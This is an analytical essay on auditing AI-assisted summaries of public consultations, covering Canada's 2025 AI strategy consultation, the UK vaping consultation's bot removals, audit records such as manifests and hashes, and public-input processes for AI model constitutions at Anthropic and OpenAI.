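In February 2026, Canada's government published the public's raw responses to a consultation on AI strategy, together with its AI-assisted summary of them. Several people then compared the two and found real omissions, but one researcher's main result reversed when he changed what he compared the summaries with.

### What Canada published

In October 2025, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), a federal department, gave the public 30 days to answer 26 questions about a new national AI strategy. It received more than 64,600 responses from 11,383 people. A task force of 28 experts also wrote 32 reports.

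ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) describes how the department processed the responses with commercial survey software and a pipeline of four language models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The pipeline cleaned the responses and sorted them into themes and subthemes, and people reviewed its work at several stages. ISED then drafted its report from the output, paraphrasing some passages and copying others.

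The sorting was therefore type (b), but the report gives no theme counts, only prose, such as six sentences on education and skills that begin "The respondents had a clear view". ISED claims a success rate of at least 90% in categorising responses but doesn't explain how it measured success. An error rate of 10% would mean about 6,500 wrongly sorted responses.

Accounts of what ISED released differ. The week the report came out, the law professor Michael Geist wrote in *An Illusion of Consensus* that the government had posted the experts' reports but not the public's responses. He seems to have missed the dataset. The report refers readers to the government's open data portal for both, and the catalogue entry from ISED (2026) gives 2 February 2026 as the dataset's publication date. The legal scholar Teresa Scassa also wrote in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that ISED had published the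 raw data, and praised it for sparing critics a slow access-to-information request.

A week after the report, the political scientist Blair Attard-Frost wrote in *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start* that ISED had removed names from the dataset, but that people's accounts of their jobs, employers and experiences could still identify them. Attard-Frost also complained that ISED had not disclosed its prompts, classification criteria, thresholds or review procedures. Outsiders could compare the responses with the finished summary, but they could not trace how ISED got from one to the other.

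### Re-reading the experts' reports

Geist uploaded the 32 expert reports to ChatGPT and Perplexity and asked for the main themes and areas of disagreement. He concluded that ISED had softened the experts' advice and made them appear to agree. For example, some experts wanted regulation quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow adoption and put Canadian firms at a disadvantage. ISED's section on safety and trust doesn't mention this dispute and describes "widespread support" for safeguards and streamlined regulation.

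Part of the difference may come from the prompts. Geist asked for disagreements, whereas ISED's stated aim was to identify common themes. He also compares one set of models with another. But his point about regulation doesn't depend on the models, because anyone can read the 32 reports and check whether the experts disagreed.

Geist also writes that some experts preferred government purchasing to grants and that the official summary doesn't engage with the issue, but this criticism needs qualifying. ISED's summary does report calls for the government to modernise procurement and act as an early customer, and it lists grants among the experts' proposals. But it omits that some experts saw grants as counterproductive, so a minister reading it would not learn that there was a choice to make between purchasing and grants.

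### Counting words in the public's responses

ISED gave no numbers, so BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, produced its own. *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* used a script to search the responses for keywords on four themes. Words about economic growth appeared in 35.6% of entries and words about harms in 34.6%. A later passage in the article gives 35% for growth and 32% for ethical harms, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

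Keywords show what people wrote about, but not what they thought of it. BetaKit's list for ethical harms included the word "ethical", so "Canada should lead the world in ethical AI" would count as a concern about harm. A complaint that the government puts economic growth ahead of artists would count towards growth.

BetaKit also found productivity words in only 21% of entries and suggested that ISED had overstated the subject's importance, because adoption by industry and government came second in ISED's list of themes. But ISED's headings follow the order of the consultation's questions, so second place doesn't imply a ranking. The missing counts are a more serious problem. When BetaKit asked how ISED had weighted the responses, the minister's office pointed to the summary and the data file without answering the question.

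### A coverage score for every respondent

The most detailed re-analysis is by Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*. He examined two of the eight topics, education and skills, and safe AI and public trust. ISED's summary of each was six sentences long. His method had three steps:

1. He joined each person's answers on a topic into one text.
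2. Software turned every text and every summary sentence into an embedding.
3. The software measured how similar each text was to each of the six sentences and kept the highest figure. This is the person's coverage score, and a score of 1 would mean that the two embeddings match exactly.

The average score means little without something to compare it with. Mahajan therefore recalculated everyone's score 2,000 times, each time treating the responses of six randomly chosen participants as the summary.

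| April 2026 version | Education and skills | Safe AI and public trust |
|---|---|---|
| Texts analysed | 2,496 | 2,757 |
| Average coverage, official summary | 0.514 | 0.533 |
| Average coverage, six random responses | 0.565 | 0.579 |
| Shortfall of the official summary | 9.1% | 8.0% |
| People counted as "excluded" | 16.9% | 15.3% |

He concluded that both summaries represented the public worse than a random set of participants' own words.

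This comparison favoured the random responses. Each one was a person's complete answer to as many as three questions, while each piece of the official summary was a single sentence. If someone writes that schools should limit AI, pay teachers more and fund libraries, a summary sentence about libraries matches only a third of that text, but another person's long answer might touch on all three points. Participants also answered the same questions in a similar style, which probably makes the software rate their texts as more alike.

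The statistical evidence was also weaker than it appeared. On both topics, the official summary scored about 2.1 standard deviations below the random average. If the random averages follow a bell curve, nearly 2% of draws would score that low, but Mahajan reports a probability below 0.1%.

### The revised result

Mahajan later revised the paper to compare the official summaries with random text of exactly the same length. According to the new abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, a website that collects governance research, the official summaries have higher average coverage, but whether the difference is statistically significant depends on the embedding model.

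Both versions used the same responses and official summaries, but changing the baseline was enough to turn a failing result into a weak pass.

The revision also corrects the number of people. The April version described 5,253 respondents, but 2,392 people had answered on both topics and were counted twice. The new abstract gives 5,253 records from 2,861 participants. The two topics are therefore less independent than they looked, since the second mostly repeats the test on the same people.

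The revised paper adds a more useful comparison, between the official summary and passages that software selected from some of the submissions, within the same length limit. Mahajan scored the passages against submissions not used in the selection. They covered people better on average than the official summary, and also did better for the people with the lowest scores. This is good evidence that six sentences could have achieved higher coverage. The passages wouldn't necessarily make a better report, because the software chose them to score well, while ISED had to write something a minister could read.

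### Why about 16% of people were "excluded"

Mahajan counted people as excluded if their score was more than one standard deviation below the average. In a normal distribution, about 15.9% of values are that low, so his 16.9% and 15.3% are close to what this cut-off would give whether the summary was good or bad. If ISED had rewritten a summary in a way that raised everyone's score by 0.1, the cut-off would also have risen by 0.1, and the software would have flagged the same people.

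| Cut-off below the average | Bell curve | Education and skills | Safe AI and public trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a standard deviation | 30.9% | 31.8% | 26.4% |
| One standard deviation | 15.9% | 16.9% | 15.3% |
| Two standard deviations | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.6% |

Only the 4.6% for safety and trust stands out, at twice the share a bell curve would give. It suggests that a small group's responses were unusually far from anything in that summary.

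The flags are also unreliable for individuals. When Mahajan repeated the analysis with two other embedding models, they classified 86% to 91% of people the same way as the first. Agreement is this high partly because most people are not flagged by any model. If each model flags about 16% of people, only around 57% to 72% of those flagged by one are also flagged by the other. Someone labelled "excluded" using one model could easily get the opposite result with another.

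Another of the April paper's statistics has a similar weakness. Mahajan extracted key phrases from the responses and the summaries, and found that participants had used 77% to 83% of the summaries' phrases, while the summaries contained only 13% to 18% of the participants' phrases. Any short, accurate summary would produce this pattern, which he called "inconsistent with good-faith compression". Six sentences copied word for word from participants would score 100% on the first measure and very low on the second, because six sentences can't contain more than 2,000 different phrases.

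### Which views the summaries covered worst

Comparisons between groups of respondents don't depend on the random baseline, and the main pattern appears in both versions of the paper. Software grouped responses with similar meanings into clusters, and GPT-4o-mini named each cluster based on its ten most typical responses. On education, Mahajan's cut-off flagged 78.6% of the 173 people whose responses criticised educational technology but none of the 335 who wrote about workforce skills. On trust, it flagged 88.1% of the 193 people in a cluster about distrust of technology and oversight.

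Mahajan interprets this as a bias against dissent, but his figures only partly support that. Three of the nine education clusters account for about 397 of the 421 people flagged, and one of those three is about holistic education and community engagement, which isn't obviously dissent. The other six clusters contain the remaining 24 flagged people. One of these six consists of 304 people who were sceptical about AI in education, so at most 8% of them were flagged. Scepticism alone therefore did not lead to a low score.

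Subject matter may explain more. The critics of educational technology wrote about companies exploiting data and taking over classrooms, and ISED's six sentences on education mention neither. Anyone can confirm this by reading the summary. These critics were about 7% of the people analysed, so a rule requiring ISED to report every concern raised by more than 5% of people would probably have covered their concerns if most of them shared them. The largest education cluster, with 387 people, opposed AI in society generally, and the summary doesn't mention opposition either.

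The case on trust is less clear, because ISED did write that many respondents "expressed strong skepticism toward generative AI" and demanded strict regulation. A distrustful respondent might consider that a fair description of her view even if the software gave her a low score. Mahajan acknowledges this problem with an example in which "AI will destroy the teaching profession" becomes "concerns about job displacement". He treats a low score as a reason to investigate, not as proof of exclusion.

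A high score can also mislead. ISED wrote that respondents emphasised critical thinking and ethical reasoning "over narrow technical training". According to Mahajan's analysis, which relied on GPT-4o-mini, the people whose responses were closest to that sentence wanted the humanities to replace AI training. The method counts them as covered by a sentence that misstates their position.

Mahajan also found that 154 people were flagged on both topics, when about 54 would be expected if the two results were unrelated. He suggests that some people's writing style makes them invisible to AI summaries, and he found that the shortest fifth of responses scored about 0.04 lower. A simpler explanation for much of the overlap is that people who reject AI do so in both answers.

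### Choosing the test before seeing the result

A critic of the government could cite Mahajan's first version and a defender could cite his second. He deserves credit for correcting the comparison, but if an audit can stop or replace a summary, the auditor has to choose the comparison before seeing the results. That means publishing the embedding model, the unit of text, the baseline, the cut-off and what will happen if the summary fails before anyone runs the audit.

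The cut-off should come from human judgement. People could read a few hundred pairs of responses and summary sentences from an earlier consultation and decide whether each sentence covers the response. The auditor would then choose the score that best separates the pairs judged as covered from the rest. Because the cut-off is fixed, the share of people flagged would fall when a summary improved.

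Outsiders who already have the Canadian data could still run a fair test. Mahajan analysed two of the eight topics, and ISED published responses and a summary for the remaining six. He or anyone else could choose a method using those two, publish it, and then apply it unchanged to the other six.

The audit's filters need the same scrutiny as the department's. Mahajan removed French responses, 71 on education and 83 on trust, which is an awkward omission in a study of representation in Canada. He also used a language model to remove some off-topic responses, though he told it to keep any that opposed AI and engaged with the question.

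Researchers can also work directly with the departments. Victoria University of Wellington's *Trialling large language models to summarise responses to public consultations* describes a trial of three models with three New Zealand ministries, covering business, education and primary industries. A partnership like this can give researchers access to material that a ministry won't release to the public.

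### Reading a sample of the responses

Neither BetaKit nor Mahajan reports having people read a random sample of the responses and record what each respondent wanted, which would be the most direct test of ISED's strongest claims. Scassa objects to one of these claims, that there was "general consensus among participants" that trust depends on transparency, accountability and robust governance, supported by certification standards, audits and AI literacy programmes. She finds this consensus convenient because it matches where she thinks the government was already heading.

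Mahajan's clusters give some reason to doubt ISED's statement. Of the 2,757 people he analysed on trust, 929, or about a third, fell into clusters that GPT-4o-mini named for rejection of AI, scepticism or distrust. But the model named each cluster from a few typical responses, and a person can distrust AI and still want audits, so these 929 people did not necessarily disagree with the statement.

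ISED adds that its conclusions are summaries and don't give "a granular view". Carole Piovesan, a lawyer, similarly told BetaKit that such reports are meant to convey only a "flavour" of the discussion. That is a reasonable defence of leaving out detail, but "general consensus" is a claim about how many people agreed. If ISED had defined it as 80% agreement, blind readers of 150 random responses could usually have told whether agreement was that high or only two-thirds.

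## Keeping the record of submissions and exclusions

A random sample of 150 responses can test a claim about all the responses only if the file it is drawn from is complete. If an official deletes 3,000 critical letters before the draw, readers could code the sample perfectly and still confirm a false majority. Election auditors guard against this with a compliance audit. A consultation has no paper ballots, so the organiser has to build the equivalent from computer records.

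### What the record should contain

| Part of the record | Contents | What an auditor does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest | A numbered entry for each submission, with its time and route of arrival | Compares the total with a count from another source, such as the web server or post room |
| Hash commitments | A hash of each submission and one of the whole list, public before the analysis starts | Recomputes them to detect later changes |
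| Change log | Every removal, merger, translation and edit, with the reason and who or what made it | Traces a sample of changes back to the originals |
| Label file | The themes that the aggregator gave each submission | Checks that every submission on the manifest has either labels or a logged removal |

The number of submissions on the manifest should equal the number analysed plus the number listed in the log as removed or merged into others.

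Merging responses can matter as much as removing them. A UK consultation on plain cigarette packaging drew 668,433 responses, of which 665,989 came from campaigns, according to Central de Noticias Madariaga's *Hacen una encuesta oficial para saber qué opina la gente* (2026). If officials had counted each campaign as one response, the total would have fallen by more than 99%. There are reasonable arguments for either method, but readers need to know which one officials chose.

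Officials also change the aggregator's output. According to DSIT, users of Consult can edit anything the tool produces, and reviewers made more than 25,000 changes to its labels in the test on the benefits consultation. Without a log of edits, an auditor who finds a wrong label can't tell whether the model or an official chose it. The log should also include statements that moderators reject, as they did in Anthropic's public drafting of principles for its chatbot.

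A hash can reveal the contents of a short submission. If a person answers three questions with three options each and adds no written comment, there are only 27 possible records, and anyone could hash all 27 to see which one matches. The organiser can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it, and releasing that number only with the record.

A hash also can't reveal deletions made before the organiser computed it. If the organiser publishes the running total and a new hash every evening, a dishonest official has less than a day to remove a submission unnoticed. Independent counts, or receipts held by participants, could expose deletions made before that day's hash.

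### The vaping consultation

In late 2023, the UK government asked the public about phasing out tobacco sales and restricting vapes. It received 118,756 responses, according to *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024). The Department of Health and Social Care removed 90,835 of them as the work of bots and analysed the other 27,921.

Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath examined these removals in a short report in *Tobacco Control* in October 2026. They relied on the department's published reports and its reply to a freedom of information request, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026). The removed responses contained only multiple-choice answers. All but two answered just three questions, and more than 99.9% of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes.

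IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses* reports that 79.6% of the responses officials kept supported the restrictions. That is at most about 22,200 people. If officials had counted every response, support would have been no higher than 19%, so the removals determined which side had a majority.

An outsider can check that 27,921 and 90,835 add up to 118,756, but all three figures come from the department. The government also used "received" loosely. The summary at the start of its response gives the number received as nearly 28,000, which leaves out the other 90,835. On the day the consultation closed, the UK government's *Plans progressed to create a smokefree generation* put the total at roughly 25,000. Officials had probably excluded the bots by then, and a manifest with daily totals would have shown when they did so.

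The department said that it removed responses whose data did not fit the path a person takes through the online form, and that these were often duplicates sent at high frequency from a few internet addresses. These are good grounds for exclusion, partly because they don't depend on which side a response took. Discarding three-quarters of the responses is not suspicious in itself. NORC, a US research organisation, describes an online survey that received 981 responses within four hours, only three of them authentic.

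However, the published grounds don't prove that no people were behind the responses. A campaign website could collect clicks from real supporters and forward them from its own server, and the department would then see many short, identical responses arriving quickly from one address. This is plausible because the benefits consultation included responses from a campaign on another website. Maani and Gilmore could not verify the department's classification or find out who sent the responses. The department says that its controls worked, according to UA.News' *AI bots submitted 76% of responses on UK vape ban*, and it may well be right, but outsiders can't check this.

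An audit of the removals could be very small. If everyone whose response officials kept had answered the question, supporters of the restrictions would have outnumbered everyone else by about 16,500. To cancel that lead, about 18% of the removed responses would have to be genuine. If that many were genuine, a random sample of 15 removed responses would include at least one genuine response 95% of the time. So if an auditor found that all 15 were fake, she would have strong evidence that the removals hadn't created a false majority. If only half the respondents answered the question, she would need a sample of 32.

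She would also need the server logs, because a row of ticked boxes looks the same whoever sent it. Outsiders have struggled to get even the responses. *The tobacco industry at the health–environment nexus* and *The UK Tobacco and Vapes Bill (2023/4)* used responses obtained by a journalist, who had asked for those of only 13 named organisations so that the department would be less likely to refuse on grounds of cost. By contrast, researchers could download 111 submissions to two Scottish consultations on disposable vapes.

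The department was more open about a smaller exclusion. A World Health Organization treaty obliges the UK to protect health policy from the tobacco industry, so the consultation asked everyone to declare any links to it. The views of the 307 people and organisations that declared links were summarised separately, and officials set them aside when deciding policy. Readers can see that 56% of this group opposed the change in the age of sale, compared with 32.2% of all respondents. But the exclusion relies on people declaring their links honestly.

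### Whether the bots used AI

Some news reports, including one by IBTimes UK and Bowthorpe's *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’* (2026), attributed the fake responses to "AI bots". The published evidence doesn't support this. The government's response refers to "automated programmes", and the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) refers to bots. IBTimes UK mentions heavily duplicated wording, but the fake responses had no free text to duplicate. A simple script that ticked the same boxes could have produced them.

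The distinction matters because this campaign was easy to detect and couldn't affect the department's analysis of written comments, since the bots wrote none. Someone using a language model could write a different letter for each fake respondent and send the letters slowly from many addresses. The department's tests might then miss them, and the fake letters would raise the theme counts as well as the totals for and against.

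### Tying each topic to a quotation

Auditors also need to trace what the aggregator did with the submissions that officials kept. Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable by Design*, describe a pipeline built for this at Utrecht and Maastricht universities. They used it on responses to the European Commission's call for evidence on the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer law. It works as follows:

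1. Software converts attached documents to text and splits them into paragraphs. It treats a comment typed into the web form as a single passage.
2. It scores each paragraph from an attachment for length and for its share of letters and digits. Paragraphs that score below 0.5 normally don't go to the model, but the software records them and why it skipped them.
3. A language model lists the topics in each remaining passage and must copy out at least one exact quotation for each topic.
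4. Software merges similar topics, and people review the rare ones.

Every stage saves its output without overwriting its input. A reader can start from a topic on the public dashboard, open a quotation and see the original paragraph around it. The dashboard also shows the topics before and after merging. The researchers had defined seven topics in advance, and merging cut the number of other topics from 1,458 to 224.

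The log of skipped paragraphs is especially useful because the scoring rule can drop important material. The score is 0.55 times a length component, plus 0.45 times a letter component, minus 0.35 times a digit component. A short recommendation with a length component of 0.2, a letter component of 0.8 and no digits would score 0.47, below the threshold. Bertaglia and colleagues acknowledge that the rule works poorly on tables and brief recommendations, and advise spot-checking what it excludes.

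Of the model's 20,951 quotations, 99.1% matched the source and about 190 did not. The check accepted near matches, so a quotation that lost the word "not" might have passed. Even an exact match shows only that the words are in the submission, so a reader still has to judge whether they support the topic. Bertaglia and colleagues leave a systematic evaluation of the topics to future work.

Quotations also can't show what the model overlooked. The model found no topic in 33.6% of the passages it received. Many of these were probably signatures or headings, which it was prompted to ignore, but an auditor looking for omissions should read a random sample of the passages without a topic.

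Even this careful system has a small discrepancy in its counts. The researchers excluded three of 4,325 entries as empty or unavailable and processed 4,322, but their diagram shows 4,066 web-form submissions and 259 documents, which add up to 4,325. The diagram probably includes the three excluded entries, and a manifest would show whether it does.

### Legal duties

The law requires officials to consider what people send, which is a weaker duty than keeping a record that outsiders can audit. In the US, the Administrative Procedure Act requires federal agencies to consider relevant comments before they adopt a rule, and a court that reviews the rule looks at the whole record. In England, the Court of Appeal held in Coughlan, a case about closing a home for disabled people, that public bodies must conscientiously take the results of a consultation into account when they decide.

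Neither duty explicitly requires a manifest, a hash or a log of removals. But officials can't consider a genuine response that they have deleted by mistake, so a log would also help them show that they obeyed the law.

UK departments also publish algorithmic transparency records, which describe the software they use. DSIT's record for Consult lists each step of the pipeline and names the model, GPT-4o. However, under "model version" it gives the version of the programming interface, dated February 2024, before OpenAI released GPT-4o. An auditor couldn't identify the exact model from that entry. The record also describes the tool in general, rather than its use in any one consultation. DSIT offers no appeals process, on the grounds that the tool makes no decisions, and leaves complaints about consultation responses to each department.

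### Publication and privacy

Publishing every submission would make auditing much easier, but free text can identify people even without their names, as critics of Canada's release pointed out. The vaping consultation had 45 respondents aged 13 or 14. If they were spread across the UK like the other respondents, about two lived in Northern Ireland. A comment about vaping at a particular school, published beside the writer's age and location, could let a classmate recognise its author.

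The organiser could publish the submissions with identifying details removed. Anyone could then search them for overlooked points, but the removed details may be what made a submission valuable, as in a carer's account of a rare illness. Redaction also changes the text, so it no longer matches its hash. The organiser can avoid this by hashing each answer or paragraph separately, then withholding one and revealing the rest. Any submission withheld entirely counts against the claim, as a missing one does. Withholding 5% of submissions would double the expected sample for a 60% majority.

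Accredited auditors could instead read everything under a duty of confidentiality, including server logs that the organiser can't publish. But the public would then have to trust the auditors, who could miss a problem or keep quiet about it. Letting opposing groups each nominate an auditor would help, as when rival parties send observers to a vote count. For the vaping consultation, a health charity and a retailers' association could have examined the same 15 or 32 removed responses.

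Sampled disclosure exposes far fewer people. The organiser commits to all the submissions, draws a sample in public and releases only the sample. A sample of 150 would have revealed about 0.5% of the responses the department analysed. Outsiders could use the sample to check common claims, but not to search for a legal flaw that one person had noticed. Some people in the sample might refuse publication, and the auditor would have to count their responses against the claim too.

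An organiser can publish some parts of a submission and keep others private. Multiple-choice answers reveal little about a person once the organiser removes age, location and other personal details. The department could have published those answers for all 118,756 responses, marked which responses it had removed, and kept the written comments private. Anyone could then have recalculated the 79.6% with and without the removed responses.

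## What collective constitution processes let outsiders check

Some AI developers have asked the public what values their models should follow. These exercises often produce a short list of rules, and two developers have published much of the input behind theirs. Outsiders can therefore trace one person's contribution further than in most government consultations.

The best-documented example is an experiment that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. Anthropic trains Claude partly with a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. During training, a model compares possible responses and picks the one that fits a principle better. Anthropic's staff had written Claude's constitution, but in the experiment about 1,000 Americans used Polis to propose principles as short statements and vote on one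 another's proposals.

### From votes to principles

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how the team got from votes to principles:

1. A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population in age, gender, income and location. To qualify, people had to have recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news about it.
2. The team wrote 21 opening statements, called seeds, as examples.
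3. Participants had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement of their own. In total, they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
4. Moderators rejected statements that were hateful, nonsensical, irrelevant, unintelligible or duplicates, and reworded some others. This left 275.
5. Polis sorted the voters into two opinion groups and scored each statement by its usual method, which multiplies the groups' shares of agreement.
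6. The team kept the highest-scoring statements until they contained 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at a score of 0.723.
7. Three people merged similar statements, first separately and then by consensus.
8. The team reworded the statements as instructions to a model, nearly all beginning "Choose the response that". The result was 75 principles.

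| Link | Arithmetic or judgement | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Judgement | Compare the participants' demographics with the population |
| Seeds | Judgement | Read all 21 |
| Moderation | Judgement | Reread the rejected statements |
| Groups and scores | Arithmetic | Recompute them from the votes |
| Cut-off | Judgement | Try other cut-offs and see what changes |
| Merging | Judgement | Compare the original statements with the merged ones |
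| Rewording | Judgement | Compare each statement with its principle |

The researchers published the anonymised votes and their code. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), a post about the same experiment, also links to the uncleaned data.

An outsider can find a discrepancy even without the code. Both accounts give an average of 34 votes per person, but 38,252 votes divided by 1,002 people is about 38. An average of 34 would need about 1,125 people. The chart of the two opinion groups shows 708 and 386 people, and their total of 1,094 matches neither 1,002 nor 1,125. Anthropic explains that the chart includes participants the team later removed as invalid, and the average may include them too. Neither account explains what made a participant invalid, but comparing the two versions of the data should show who was removed. The discrepancy probably didn't affect the principles.

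The effect of the screening questions is harder to check. Huang and colleagues expected little bias because a survey had found that 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But the screen was stricter, requiring people to have both discussed and read about the subject, and the researchers don't report how many people it turned away. They used it because pilots without it produced many nonsense statements.

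Outsiders can easily recompute the scores, but the scores are less precise than three decimal places suggest. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that in systems like Polis, most people vote on only a small share of the statements. In this experiment, each statement received about 139 votes on average, assuming all the votes went to the 275 that survived moderation. Suppose about 90 of those came from the larger group and 49 from the smaller. A statement that 85% of each group supported would have a true score of 0.72, but by chance its measured score could fall between about 0.62 and 0.83.

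The median score was 0.70, so the cut-off fell near the middle of the range. If Polis had happened to show people different statements, some statements near the cut-off would probably have ended up on the other side of it. An outsider could measure this by repeatedly drawing random samples of the voters, recalculating the scores, and counting how often each statement passes.

### One statement that got in and one that did not

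One participant submitted the statement "Never sexually harass". The moderators rewrote it as "The AI should never sexually harass users", which was popular enough to pass the cut-off without being merged. The team then turned it into principle 10, which tells the model to choose the response "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users". This shifted the focus from what the AI should do, which people had voted on, to how users would see its response. Anyone can spot the change because every version is public, but the researchers report no vote on the final wording.

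Merging can add content too. The team combined three statements, which said that the AI should not say racist or sexist things, should not encourage racism, and should not discriminate on race or sexual preference. The resulting principle also tells the model not to encourage sexism, which none of the three mentions. Few voters would object, but nobody knows how the combined sentence would have scored. Merging also hides how many people raised an idea. Anthropic says keeping the duplicates might have preserved majority opinion better, and that it is not sure it made the right choice.

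Moderators removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" before scoring. They judged it irrelevant because the model could not report anything, so no training principle could make it do so. That was fair for a chatbot in 2023 but would not hold for a model that can send email. Outsiders who disagree with the removal can't work out how the statement would have scored, because most participants probably never saw it. By contrast, "AI should be an ordained minister" failed because too few people agreed with it, which anyone can confirm from the votes.

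Moderators removed 852 of the 1,127 statements, about three-quarters. According to Anthropic, the Collective Intelligence Project did this alone, using criteria it had chosen with Anthropic. Both accounts give the criteria and some examples, but not a reason for each removal. A critic could read all 852 in an afternoon instead of relying on a sample.

### Principles that began as the organisers' own words

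Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that the seeds materially affected the result, because only the first few voters were more likely to see them. But the wording of nine of the 21 seeds is recognisable in the final list of 75 principles. When a participant's statement about helpfulness duplicated a seed, the team kept the seed's wording.

Seven seed statements came from Anthropic's constitution, and five of those are among the nine. One is that the AI should respect human rights such as freedom, equal treatment and protection from discrimination. Anthropic's post quotes the resulting principle as an example of the public agreeing with the company's constitution, but doesn't mention that the constitution inspired the statement.

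Both accounts also give two examples of public statements that failed because the opinion groups disagreed. One puts the common good ahead of individual rights, and the other puts individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. The organisers wrote both as seed statements.

The evidence shows that the public constitution was partly a vote on the organisers' suggestions. This doesn't make the nine principles illegitimate, because people could vote against the seeds, and most of the seeds, including one about supporting democracy, are not in the final list. Anyone with the data can check whether the seeds received more votes than other statements. The organisers could have made this easier by marking each principle that began as a seed.

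Comparing the two constitutions also required judgement. Staff tagged each principle with a word or two and counted roughly 50% overlap in concepts. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) prints the overlapping principles in bold, so readers can dispute each match. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026), a critique of the company's approach, describes the same figure as 50% divergence.

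The instructions told participants that Anthropic would use the rules "to directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior". The team trained only a research model on them, and Claude continued to use the constitution that Anthropic's staff had written. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* argues that Anthropic has shown that public drafting is feasible, but that its own constitution still lacks democratic authorisation. Publishing the votes lets outsiders check the list of rules, but it doesn't oblige the company to use them.

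Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether the research model followed the public's list of principles. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of this, and instead compared the model with one trained in the same way on Anthropic's constitution. The research model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested and performed about equally on language and maths. These results show that the list had some effect, but not that the model follows any particular principle.

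### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Participants each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, all chosen by OpenAI. They ranked four possible responses to each prompt and explained their choices, rather than voting on rules.

OpenAI then prompted a reasoning model to rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. On average, its rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

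The 80% figure is weaker evidence that people agree with the document than it appears to be. If OpenAI counted agreement on pairs of responses, two random rankings would agree half the time. OpenAI also acknowledges that its ranking model was trained partly on data related to human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. The model might therefore agree with people even on questions the document doesn't cover. A useful check would be to have the same model rank the responses without the Model Spec and measure how much the agreement falls.

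OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns, proposed edits, and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed.

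OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against its safety policy, product changes already under way, and risks that participants had not considered, such as mass manipulation. It adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. It also said it was less likely to change rules at the higher levels of the document, especially those at the platform level.

OpenAI released the dataset of public input, so outsiders can recalculate which responses people preferred. They can be less sure what rule the rankings imply. For example, someone who ranks a cautious answer about an election first may want the model to avoid taking sides, or may just prefer short answers. Participants' written explanations help, but OpenAI acknowledges that only the participants could say whether a proposal reflects what they meant, and it didn't ask them.

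A company has good reasons to keep the final decision, since it is responsible for what it releases and may know about risks that participants don't. But the public should know how much power the process gives it. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale from political theory that runs from staged participation, through consultation, to real control, and argues that any such process should state where it falls. OpenAI's process was a consultation, as its post makes fairly clear. In a consultation, an auditor can check whether the company reported people's views accurately, but not whether it was right to overrule them.

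### Asking participants about the final text

The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues described in 2024, is designed to produce a statement that a group can accept. Participants write their opinions on a question, and a language model drafts several candidate statements. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose a winner. Participants then judge the result themselves.

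The voting rule is arithmetic, so anyone with the predicted rankings can repeat it. The predictions are harder to check. Suppose a group of five has two candidate statements, and the model predicts that three people prefer the first and two prefer the second. If one of those three actually prefers the second, the second should have won. All five might still endorse the first as acceptable, so their endorsement would not reveal the mistake.

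The remedy is to ask participants to rank all the candidate statements, including the rejected ones. This is easy in a small group. In a large one, the organiser could ask a random sample and check whether their real rankings produce the same winner. Participants still could not rank statements that the model never drafted.

### Interviews with 81,000 people

Newer projects collect much more text. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on interviews in which Claude asked its users, across 159 countries and 70 languages, what they hope for and fear from AI. According to FAUN.dev's *Anthropic asked 81000 people what they want from AI*, 80,508 people took part during one week in December 2025, and Anthropic published the results in March 2026. Classifiers built with Claude sorted the answers by subjects such as hopes and concerns. Anthropic says its interview tool identifies themes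 and picks out quotations, and researchers help validate and interpret the findings.

The published report contains findings, regional breakdowns, charts and selected quotations. A quotation shows that somebody held a view, but not how common it was or whether the classifier labelled similar answers correctly. An outsider would need a random sample of the transcripts to check those things.

A sample of 150, the size suggested earlier for consultations, would average only about two interviews per language. If the classifiers work worse in less common languages, the auditor would have to draw a separate sample for each language she wanted to check. She would also need people who can read those languages, because if Claude translated the transcripts, its mistakes could affect both the original labels and the check.

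Claude asked the questions as well as sorting the answers, so even with access to the transcripts, outsiders would not know whether a different interviewer would have drawn out different concerns. An auditor could test for this by randomly assigning new participants to Claude, another company's model or a human interviewer, then having readers code all the transcripts without knowing who conducted each interview.

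Under its privacy terms for interviews after 23 March 2026, Anthropic may share participants' data with selected researchers or journalists, subject to the participants' choices. That would let outsiders check the data without making everyone's interview public. However, Anthropic would choose the outsiders, and the terms don't cover the December interviews.

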